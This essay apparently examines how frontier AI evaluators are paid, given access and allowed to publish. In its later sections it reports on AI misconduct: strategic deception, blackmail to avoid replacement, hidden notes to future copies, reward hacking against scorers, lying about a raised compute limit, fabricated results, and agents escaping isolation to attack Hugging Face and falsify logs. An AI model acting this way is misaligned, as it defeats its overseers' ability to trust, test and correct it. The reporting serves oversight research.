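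METR's access to OpenAI's models clearly improved. In April 2025 it had to judge o3 from its outputs. By June 2026 it had both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a version without the usual restrictions, as well as the raw reasoning. The evidence that testers got more time is much weaker. METR had about as long to test GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as o3, and in July 2026 some testers told Axios that their time had shrunk.

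METR's rights improved less than its access. OpenAI could legally have stopped METR from publishing any conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol's risks that depended on non-public information. METR said both sides informally understood OpenAI's review to be a check for confidential material, and that it changed no conclusions because of the review. It also told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

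### Why developers set these terms

The Frontier Model Forum argues that assessors should receive only the information they need, and only after showing they can protect it. Developers have good reason to be careful with a model version that has no safeguards, since a leak could help criminals. That risk explains why a developer might require a secure room or turn down an evaluator with poor security, but not why an evaluator that has already passed the security checks should get one week instead of four.

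Experts interviewed for *Audit Cards* described a conflict between the time evaluators need and the commercial pressure to release quickly. One said it was hard to measure the time and other resources that went into an evaluation when the situation was chaotic. Several said they would welcome agreed time frames. Because a developer chooses its own release date, a tight schedule is partly a decision about how much testing to allow.

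Developers also keep changing their models until shortly before launch. The Forum wants assessors to test representative versions so that their findings apply to the released product, but such a version may exist only for the last few days. Evaluators could prepare on an early checkpoint and repeat the most important tests on the final one, although the late bug warning for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how easily that plan can go wrong.

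Even a test of the final model can go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or the software around it can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds and let it expire when those conditions change. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wants outside testing to begin during training because a dangerous model could do harm before its developer releases it. That would also give evaluators more time, but they would be testing versions that nobody outside the company will ever use.

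OpenAI's account of the o3 tests is more favourable than the press coverage. In its system card, OpenAI stresses that it gave several assessors early access, shared internal results with METR and helped METR interpret them. METR has also defended OpenAI's review of its reports, saying it is very reasonable for a developer to check that its secrets aren't accidentally disclosed. Lucas Sato of METR listed what was removed from the GPT-5 report: details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about the interim report. He said that none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone. Readers mostly have to take METR's word for that, but they at least know what kind of material is missing.

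### Do paid evaluators get different terms?

Several kinds of evaluator tested o3 and o4-mini, which allows a rough comparison. METR took no fee. Irregular's founders have said that OpenAI was a source of revenue, and Apollo favours payment for evaluators, but OpenAI did not state in its system card whether it paid either of them for this work. According to OpenAI, all three private evaluators had access to early checkpoints and launch candidates, and two government institutes had early access to these versions too. OpenAI gave the length of testing only for METR, so Apollo or Irregular could have had more time or less.

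METR was unpaid but still had short testing windows and confidentiality agreements, and its access improved between 2025 and 2026 while it continued to refuse payment. Payment therefore can't be the cause of METR's difficult terms, and it probably isn't the main cause for other evaluators if their terms are similar. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that short windows and limited access were "downstream" of developers providing access voluntarily. In an early statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR called its pre-release work informal and said it had no formal arrangements or access commitments.

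Payment could still affect how an evaluator responds to bad terms. METR can turn down a rushed test without losing income, whereas a vendor that needs the income may accept it and write a report that is either more or less cautious.

METR has also evaluated models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba without either company's involvement. Because anyone can download these models, their developers can't set a deadline or withhold the released version. But such tests come after release, too late to influence the launch.

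### How often reports disclose the terms

*Audit Cards* surveyed 20 evaluation reports on frontier models, published between 2023 and early 2025 by developers and outside evaluators. Its researchers scored each report from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive) on how much it disclosed about several topics, not on the quality of the testing.

The reports described the tests much better than the conditions the evaluators worked under. They averaged 1.25 for what the evaluators tested and 1.15 for how they tested it, but only 0.35 for access and resources, which includes the level of access, computing power and time. Just 7 of the 20 gave any information on this topic, and none gave enough for the top score. Only 3 described how the developer had chosen the evaluators, any conflicts of interest or the contracts. These mostly discussed the people hired to provide human scores for comparison,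 not the main evaluation team.

Outside evaluators weren't much more open than developers. Of the seven reports in the survey that came from METR, Apollo or the government institutes, three gave some information about access and none gave any about selection, conflicts of interest or contracts. The sample is small and not random. It also ends before METR began publishing the notes on independence and the dated log that make METR's later work easier to judge.

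No report in the survey specified when its findings would stop being valid. Of the 21 governance frameworks that the researchers examined, including laws, international statements and companies' own policies, 8 called for reports to cover matters such as selection and conflicts of interest, and only 2 called for them to cover the evaluators' access and resources.

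## Payment and publication terms when evaluators work inside the developer

In an embedded evaluation, outside evaluators work in the developer's offices with access to some of its internal systems and staff. They can watch a model during training and see how the company responds to its own test results, which evaluators who aren't embedded normally can't do. But the developer decides whom to let in, and sometimes pays them.

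In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Altman offered evaluators "employee-like access" after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

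### Anthropic's agreement with Accenture

Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced the company's first agreement. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes red-teaming models, testing safeguards and assessing whether models behave as intended. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years "in building capacity in this area". Accenture described the same investment more loosely as "in AI safety". Neither company called the investment a fee, and it could include spending on resources such as Anthropic's own staff and computing power, so the figure doesn't show how much Accenture will receive.

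Anthropic pays Accenture directly for now, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. In the long run, Anthropic wants governments or a pooled fund to pay for embedded evaluation. Accenture can do similar work for other developers, and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators.

Losing Anthropic's fees would barely affect Accenture, which had revenue of about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year, but it might noticeably affect Faculty. Faculty had about 400 staff when Accenture agreed to buy it in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK's Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026). Under the cost assumptions used earlier for Irregular, 400 people would cost roughly $75 million to $150 million a year. The table compares three possible annual payments with the size of both companies. The largest, $200 million,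 assumes that Anthropic's whole $1 billion would go to Accenture in equal annual instalments.

| Annual payment from Anthropic | Share of Accenture's revenue | Compared with Faculty's estimated costs |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.01% | 7% to 13% |
| $50 million | 0.07% | 33% to 67% |
| $200 million | 0.3% | 133% to 267% |

These comparisons are rough because many of Faculty's staff work for governments and hospitals and may cost less than specialist hackers, and Accenture may use people from outside Faculty. But even a $50 million payment could make Anthropic very important to Faculty, much as a client can matter to an audit firm's local office but not to the whole firm. However, Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, is also Accenture's chief technology officer, so he has more reason than most local managers to worry about the parent company's reputation.

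### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

On the day of the agreement, AI researchers published a letter asking that no developer own an evaluator, that evaluators have no other significant business with the developers they assess, and that evaluators' pay not depend on what they find.

Accenture meets the ownership criterion, because it is a listed company that no developer owns, but it fails the criterion on other business. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that the two companies were forming the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, a consulting practice built around Anthropic's Claude models. About 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude, and the companies would invest together in a centre for designing new Claude products. Anthropic is described in the announcement as one of Accenture's "select strategic partners", so it is hard to argue that this business is insignificant.

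Accenture earns money by helping banks, hospitals and governments use the models that Faculty will evaluate. If Faculty reported that Claude was unsafe, some of those customers might cancel their projects, and Accenture would lose revenue even if Anthropic didn't object to the report.

The relationship also gives Accenture some power over Anthropic. Amodei said that giving tens of thousands of Accenture's developers Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would be Anthropic's largest deployment yet. Anthropic would therefore lose much more by falling out with Accenture than with a 20-person vendor. This should help Accenture negotiate a good price and decent access, but it doesn't make Accenture independent, because both companies make more money when customers trust Claude.

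Accenture has a similar conflict with OpenAI. BNN Bloomberg's *Accenture, Anthropic strike multi-year partnership to boost AI adoption* (2025) reports that a week before the Anthropic partnership, Accenture announced a deal to train its staff on OpenAI's products and use them in its work.

It's unclear whether the agreement meets the letter's condition on payment. A fixed fee would formally meet it, but Anthropic could still decline to renew the contract after a bad report. As in DeAngelo's model, the concern is the loss of future fees, which a ban on payments that depend on findings doesn't prevent. A five-year contract that Anthropic couldn't cancel over a finding would give the evaluator more protection, at least until the last year or so, as renewal approaches.

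### METR inside Anthropic

In October, METR got better terms from Anthropic without taking a fee. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture.

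Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic is encouraging its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks.

Anthropic is creating three levels of access for evaluators:

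| Level | Information | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More than at the first level | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and evaluators can object publicly |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level |

In October, METR was the only evaluator at the third level. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, was at the first level and was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said that its other partnerships, including the one with Faculty, were at an early stage and had more limited access and publication rights. Faculty, which Anthropic pays, therefore had weaker rights than METR, which it doesn't pay, even though Anthropic had promised access "comparable to an employee's" when it announced the Accenture partnership. Faculty may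 gain similar rights over time, since METR had worked with Anthropic for years.

METR had to bargain for these rights. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. Amodei's public promise probably helped METR, because Anthropic would have looked bad if it couldn't reach an agreement with the best-known independent evaluator. METR could also hold out without losing a fee.

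Working without a fee is expensive, though. The Tribune reports that Anthropic expected nonprofits such as METR to fund their own pilots. On the cost assumptions used above, six people would cost METR's donors about $1.1 million to $2.3 million a year. Similar teams at four developers would need 24 people. That is about half of METR's staff at the high end of Brundage and colleagues' estimate of its size, and more than its entire staff at the low end. Donors would have to fund a much larger METR, or someone else would have to pay for most of this work.

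METR's policy of refusing developers' money hasn't ended doubts about its independence from Anthropic. METR began inside ARC, for which Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million in grants in 2022. Holden Karnofsky, who co-led Open Philanthropy at the time, is married to Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders. The grants came from a foundation, so they don't contradict METR's policy, but they show that an evaluator can have ties to a developer that a rule about fees doesn't cover. METR's later move away from that funder should reduce the concern.

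### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI named its first embedded evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They were Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a search for signs that models try, or would try in future, to subvert the systems meant to control them. Transluce will check whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. Goodfire will study models' internals during training and help to fix problems. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers.

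The evaluators' terms also differ. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account. Apollo's announcement also makes its terms fairly clear. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* both describe the announcement.

| Term | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
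| Payment | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | None, if METR followed its usual policy | None, but OpenAI covers computing power, devices and workspace |
| Duration | Four months | Unclear | Unclear | Six weeks from early December |
| OpenAI approves the evaluator's staff | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| Access | Selected models, checkpoints, code and training data; employees approved by OpenAI | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | A handful of models, including their raw reasoning; selected tests and transcripts |
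| Redaction | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential information | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publication | Information from employees needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence | Unclear | Unclear | No results on internal-only models |
| Appeal | Can publicly explain how limits affected its work | Unclear | Unclear | OpenAI's executives, then a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

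Apollo is probably paid. OpenAI said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offered compensation to all its outside assessors and that some declined. Apollo has argued that evaluators should receive fair compensation, so it had little reason to decline. This inference rests on both organisations' general policies, which may not apply to this pilot.

Goodfire is probably paid too, since it is a venture-funded firm doing work that OpenAI's researchers will use. thezvi writes that the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, but he is also guessing. He relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A purchase would have violated the researchers' condition on ownership. The refusal suggests that Goodfire isn't desperate for OpenAI's money, but its investors may still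 hope for another offer, which would give the firm a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

### Criticism of the access

OpenAI's evaluators will have far more time than those who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three researchers, two of them from METR, first got two days on site and eventually six. They had at most 18 working days between them and relied heavily on AI agents to get through the material. Apollo's six people would have a combined total of about 500 working days over four months.

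The main complaint is about what the evaluators can do with that time. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

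Employees can point evaluators to problems that nobody thought to include in the scope. An evaluator with thousands of documents may never find the one that matters unless someone mentions it. But employees are less likely to volunteer bad news if the company knows who is talking to the evaluators.

OpenAI had recently fired three safety employees, including Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for two of the Hugging Face investigators. According to thezvi, the apparent reason was that they had shared information inappropriately while working with outsiders. He argues that the firings, justified or not, could discourage other employees from talking. Korbak called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to "quietly walk back".

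thezvi, who welcomed the agreements as a first step, also noted that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Anthropic had listed this as one of the main things that embedded evaluators could do.

Mother Jones objects that OpenAI, in many cases, approves the people on the evaluators' teams. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it is not a neutral observer, but Transluce confirms that the staff it sends need OpenAI's approval. Transluce says OpenAI can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company that lets outsiders see its unreleased models has good reason to check the first two. Screening for conflicts of interest is more awkward, because OpenAI could describe a persistent critic as having one.

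OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that evaluators could ask to speak to other employees. In a passage that thezvi quotes, the company says it is trying to balance deep access with security, confidentiality and the independence of the assessments. Both developers also worry that evaluators could take secrets to a competitor, a risk that grows as evaluators see more and work for more than one developer.

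These reasons can justify a slow start, but they are less convincing as a defence of calling the programme employee-like. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

### Who controls what evaluators publish

OpenAI's older contracts gave it more control over publication. According to excerpts it released in 2025, evaluators needed OpenAI's written approval to publish their research. The contract terms were also confidential, so an evaluator would have needed permission to describe the conditions of its work.

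One clause let evaluators reuse their work in research and education but not commercially. If the contract counted tests as part of that work, a vendor that built a new test for OpenAI might have been unable to sell it to another developer. That would leave the vendor more exposed to hold-up, in which OpenAI demands better terms after the vendor has already invested in the test.

METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's internal monitoring system in July and August 2026. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose that it had done so.

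The November agreements improve on this. Apollo and Transluce can both explain publicly how redactions affected their conclusions.

An invented example shows why this right matters. Suppose that 20 of 100 evaluations find a serious problem, and the developer redacts it from 10 of those reports. The developer also redacts harmless trade secrets from 10 of the other 80. If evaluators can't mention redactions, 90 reports look clean, but about 11% of them omit a serious problem. If evaluators can mention redactions, readers see 70 clean reports that they can trust and 20 redacted ones, half of which omit a serious problem. Readers still can't tell which half, because the legitimate redactions make the others look less suspicious. The evaluator could help readers tell them apart by explaining how much each redaction affected its conclusions.

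Apollo's agreement bars OpenAI from withholding or redacting something merely because it is unfavourable, but lets it redact confidential evidence behind a conclusion. The ban will be hard to enforce because the most damaging evidence about an unreleased model will often be confidential too. Apollo could still publish its conclusion, but readers would have to trust it without seeing the redacted evidence.

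Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless it can verify the information independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. This rule protects OpenAI from mistaken or careless remarks, and a formal statement would make the company accountable for its accuracy. But the rule also gives OpenAI a say over whether Apollo can publish the information that employees are best placed to provide. Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions, so refusing would at least have a downside for OpenAI.

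Under its stricter agreement, Transluce can't publish any results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Such models can be more capable than released ones. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests missed deception only in an internal model, it couldn't publish that finding.

The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full, unredacted findings. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee, either directly or through OpenAI's executives. This is better than having no appeal, since the committee can block a release. But the committee belongs to the board of the foundation behind OpenAI, which Transluce is evaluating, and its chair, Zico Kolter, co-founded Gray Swan.

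A model's release date may also affect what evaluators can publish. The 2025 contracts defined a non-public model as one that OpenAI hadn't released by the evaluator's proposed publication date, and the definition applied to each version separately. Results on an early checkpoint could therefore stay confidential even after OpenAI released a later version of the same model. It's unclear whether Transluce's agreement works the same way.

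*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of the seven principles the company set out in September also asks for time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. A short delay is sensible when a finding would help an attacker, but a long one could keep a bad result secret until after the model is released.

### AEF-1

Transluce plans to describe its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for evaluators' minimum operating conditions. It clearly satisfies any condition on outcome-dependent pay, because it takes no payment. Its access is harder to judge, because it can ask for more during the pilot but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Readers should then be able to discount the result if OpenAI refuses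 something important.

A standard like this could also make evaluators' terms easier to compare. Most of the entries for Goodfire and METR in the table above are unclear or rest on general policies. If all four evaluators reported the same details, each would know what the others had negotiated, and a developer would find it harder to give one of them worse terms unnoticed.

### Apollo's dispute with OpenAI

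EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by early December, Apollo was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot so much that Apollo might be unable to answer its main questions. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo's announcement had described four areas, including training, tests and internal use.

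If Apollo's account is right, this looks a lot like hold-up. Apollo had committed six people to the pilot, which would be 30% to 40% of its staff on Brundage and colleagues' estimate, though Apollo has probably grown since then. Once Apollo had reorganised its work around OpenAI, leaving would have been expensive, so OpenAI could offer less than Apollo expected.

A less troubling possibility is that OpenAI, which planned Apollo's assessment in two stages, disagreed with Apollo about what the first stage should include. Apollo had said earlier that the terms didn't meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, so it knew it was accepting less than it wanted.

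While the work was still going on, Apollo criticised OpenAI, which probably pays it. Apollo's right to discuss the limits of its access made this easier, but it could not make OpenAI widen the scope of the work.

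## What evaluators have reported when the results were bad

There are four kinds of negative finding, and some damage a developer far more than others. A capability finding is evidence that a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a company's network. A misbehaviour finding is evidence that a model lied, cheated or ignored its instructions. A safeguard finding exposes a fault in the developer's own tests or protections. Release advice is a recommendation not to deploy the model, at least in its current form.

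Findings about capabilities probably harm a developer least, because a model that is good at hacking is usually good at programming too, and customers will pay for that. Findings of misbehaviour are embarrassing, but METR has seen it in models from several developers, and a company can promise to fix it in the next version. Findings that safeguards are weak reflect badly on the company's own staff. Advice against releasing a model directly threatens income, and a developer that ignores it will look reckless if something goes wrong. If payment makes evaluators timid, paid evaluators are likely to report capabilities freely but say much less about safeguards and release.

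### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

The best-known advice on whether to release a model came from a paid evaluator. Anthropic wrote in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 that it had "contracted with" Apollo Research to test an early version of the model for sabotage and deception. Anthropic didn't disclose the fee, but few published evaluations include even this much information about the commercial relationship.

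Apollo found that this version deceived people strategically more than any other frontier model it had studied, and sometimes kept up a deception when asked follow-up questions. Apollo also saw it try to write self-spreading computer worms, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for future copies of itself. The model was less able than two earlier Claude models to sabotage other AI systems, and Apollo didn't think it was capable enough to cause a catastrophe, but Apollo still advised Anthropic not to deploy it inside or outside the company.

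Anthropic printed this summary in Apollo's own words and said its staff had seen much the same thing. It attributed most of the problem to a fault that made the early version too willing to follow harmful instructions, and said it had not yet fixed this fault when Apollo ran its tests. It also noted that most of the tests told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost" and some used obviously made-up company names. Even so, Anthropic called the increase in deception since its previous model "highly concerning".

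Anthropic then released a later version without results from Apollo on that version. The company relied on its own automated audits to conclude that the model now behaved roughly like others already on the market. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* found it strange that Anthropic hadn't hired Apollo again for the final version, but thought companies that didn't admit such risks at all were far worse.

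The case shows that a paid evaluator can advise a client against releasing a model and see that advice published. This was easier for Apollo because its advice was about a version that Anthropic could still fix, and because Anthropic was already publishing unflattering results of its own. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model tried to blackmail an engineer in 84% of runs, though Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave it no other way to avoid being replaced. Advising against the release of a finished model a week before its launch would be harder for Apollo, and publishing that advice would be harder for Anthropic.

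### METR on cheating by o3 and GPT-5.6 Sol

METR takes no fee, so its reports give a rough idea of what evaluators say when they have no income from the developer to lose. OpenAI's o3 system card of April 2025 summarised METR's finding that the model cheated in roughly 1% of attempts.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), published two months later, described the problem in much more detail. An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on a broad set of software tasks, but more than 43 times as often, or in about 30% of runs or more, on METR's tests of AI research skills. On one task, it cheated every time. In another case, METR asked o3 to write a fast program, but it instead found and returned the answer that the scoring system had already calculated. It also disabled a step that the scorer needed to time the program properly.

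METR then asked o3 whether that plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" all ten times. On the task where METR tried telling o3 not to cheat, the instruction made almost no difference. When METR presented the same task as a way to help scientists, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts. METR knew of only one comparable case among the people who had done its tasks, even though they were paid more for better scores.

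OpenAI's summary said that the rate varied between tasks and linked to METR's full report, so it wasn't misleading. But anyone who remembered only "roughly 1%" would have badly misunderstood how o3 behaved on research tasks.

After releasing o3, OpenAI helped METR study the model's cheating. It ran METR's detection program on 2,752 of METR's past queries to the model and shared 25 examples of the model's reasoning, the 15 that the program rated most suspicious and 10 chosen at random from the rest. METR confirmed that the reasoning in the flagged examples was about cheating. It thought this cheating was fairly harmless because it was so obvious, and worried more that developers might train models to cheat in ways that are harder to notice.

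In June 2026, METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model it had tested with its usual scaffold. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Because of the cheating, METR couldn't reliably measure what Sol could do. METR still concluded that Sol wouldn't make fully automated AI research possible, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This reassuring conclusion may well be right, but it rested partly on evidence from the developer.

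METR also found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught incidents inside the company and told METR about them, including attempts by the model to get another copy to hide evidence of misbehaviour. That is fair, since a company that missed or hid such incidents would be more worrying. But METR added that if future models appeared to misbehave much less, they might just have learned to avoid detection, and an ordinary pre-release test couldn't establish whether they had.

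OpenAI didn't dispute the finding. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published 13 days after METR's report, acknowledged "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results", as quoted by R&D World. OpenAI treated Sol as high-risk for hacking and for biological and chemical weapons, but not for AI self-improvement.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had found a way to leave each other messages and files, and exchanged more than 70,000 of them. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could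 fool it. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the record of what they did, always on a small scale.

Some facts in the report reflect badly on OpenAI's precautions. The agents communicated through a store of software packages that didn't separate one user's activity from another's. They also worked out how to produce the codes that would prove they had completed their tasks, but many agents didn't use the codes because they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. As far as METR understands, OpenAI hadn't set up such a check, so the cheating would have worked.

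The agreed scope left out OpenAI's own investigation, its planned fixes and some earlier incidents during training. METR therefore described several failures without judging how well OpenAI had dealt with them.

METR took no payment for this work but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. METR's private report contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR had to paraphrase some of the others. METR told readers that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what METR had marked in the text.

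METR acknowledged in a footnote that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies and that it didn't want to discourage them from inviting investigators after future incidents. It said these concerns had affected its judgement during drafting, editing and negotiations over redactions, but it stood by its main conclusions. METR also changed the report's emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI, which it said it hadn't done for the Sol report two months earlier.

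This is the clearest public evidence that a developer's goodwill affects how an evaluator writes, and it comes from an evaluator that accepts no fees.

OpenAI responded fairly well to METR's private drafts. METR twice pointed out problems with the data it had received, and each time OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them more data. But a commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted legislation to force companies to admit investigators after serious incidents.

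### Apollo and Irregular on o3

Irregular and Apollo also tested o3 and the smaller o4-mini. Both evaluators probably had income from OpenAI, though it's unclear whether OpenAI paid for these tests.

Apollo found some scheming, though less than in OpenAI's earlier o1. In one test, Apollo gave a model a limit of 100 computing credits and told it not to change the limit. The model raised the limit to 500 for a helper program and then lied about it to an administrator. In another test, o3 promised not to use a certain tool and then used it. Apollo thought the models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by scheming, but warned that they could cause smaller harms without proper monitoring.

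Irregular reported that o3 was better at hacking than an earlier model, o3-mini, and solved 16 of 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Irregular concluded that o3 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

In its report on the same models, METR found that o3 was more capable than other public models and had exceeded METR's projections, but it didn't think the results showed a significant risk of catastrophe. All three evaluators described something worrying and then reached a calm conclusion. METR took no payment, so payment doesn't obviously explain this.

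### Do government evaluators report more?

Taxpayers fund the UK's AI Security Institute, so its reports could show what an evaluator says when it doesn't need a developer's money. The ideal comparison would be between its report and a commercial evaluator's report on the same model and risk.

The taxpayer-funded British and American government institutes both tested o3's hacking ability, as did Irregular. OpenAI's section on outside assessments gives results only from METR, Apollo and Irregular. It describes what the two government institutes tested but not what they found.

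US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as the two government institutes were then called, published their own report on o1. They tested the model's abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and shared their first findings with OpenAI before it released the model. Apollo tested o1 for scheming, so any difference between the two sets of results could simply be because the evaluators were looking for different things.

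*Audit Cards* gives the governments' report on o1 an average of about 1.2 out of 2 for how much it disclosed, compared with 0.78 for METR's report on o1 and 0.89 for OpenAI's system card. The governments' report also did better than the other two at justifying its methods and stating their limitations. But an earlier report from the UK institute scored only 0.67, so the advantage isn't consistent. Even a very thorough report can also leave out an awkward finding.

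State funding doesn't necessarily make an evaluator more willing to advise on whether a model should be released. *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping AI Corporations*, a critical essay by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, quotes the UK institute as saying it doesn't aim to designate any system as safe. The adviser also notes that several of the institute's leaders used to work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Developers don't pay the institute fees, but it has depended on them for access to test their models before release.

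For o1 and o3, then, the published reports don't show whether the institute tells the public things that paid evaluators leave out.

### Which findings are on record

The table groups these cases with the review in which researchers from METR and Redwood found flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system in the summer of 2026.

| Evaluation | Payment | Capability | Misbehaviour | Safeguards | Advice not to release |
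|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo: early Claude Opus 4 | Contract with Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Apollo: o3 and o4-mini | Probably paid | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Irregular: o3 and o4-mini | OpenAI was a client; fee for this work unconfirmed | Yes | No | No | No |
| METR: o3 and o4-mini | No fee | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| METR: GPT-5.6 Sol | No fee | No reliable result | Yes | No | No |
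| METR, with a Redwood researcher: Hugging Face attack | No fee; about $400,000 of free model use | Yes | Yes | Yes, but OpenAI's response was out of scope | No release at stake |
| METR and Redwood: OpenAI's monitoring system | No fee if METR followed its policy; Redwood's terms unclear | Not the subject | Not the subject | Yes | No release at stake |

The vendors reported dangerous capabilities in all three of their evaluations, misbehaviour in two and safeguard faults in none. They advised against release in one. Only one of the three is confirmed to have been done under a paid contract, and in that one the vendor reported dangerous capabilities and misbehaviour and advised against release. METR and its partners reported dangerous capabilities in two of their four evaluations, misbehaviour in three and safeguard faults in two. METR didn't advise against release in either of the two evaluations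 where a release was at stake.

This evidence only partly supports the idea that payment makes evaluators timid. The vendors' silence about safeguards is consistent with it, but the only advice against release came from the evaluator with the clearest commercial contract.

The gap on safeguards could also have an innocent explanation. METR and Redwood found those faults when OpenAI had let them examine its systems or records, while Apollo and Irregular were testing models. There were also only three evaluations, and if each had a 25% chance of finding a safeguard fault that the vendor would report, there would still be a 42% chance that none would be reported.

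A wider count might remove the gap. The seven cases here are among the best known, and *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* counted about 166 outside evaluations in system cards alone. Gray Swan is paid to break through safeguards, so some of the system cards that cite its work may well report successful attacks, though reporting a successful attack is milder than telling a developer that its whole approach to testing is inadequate.

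### Why published reports can't settle the question

A count of published findings can't separate how often evaluators find problems from how often they report them. If f is the share of evaluations that find a serious problem, and r is the share of those problems that the evaluator reports, the public sees a rate of

f × r

If one evaluator finds serious problems in 10% of its tests and reports all of them, and another finds them in 30% and reports a third, both publish bad results for 10% of their tests. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the public record what share of its bad results an evaluator reports. They would need another source, such as a separate evaluator with the same access or problems that came to light after release.

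Developers also choose which results go in their system cards and often write the summaries. Anthropic quoted Apollo at length but didn't have to. Readers can check a developer's summary only when there is another source, such as the report METR published on o3.

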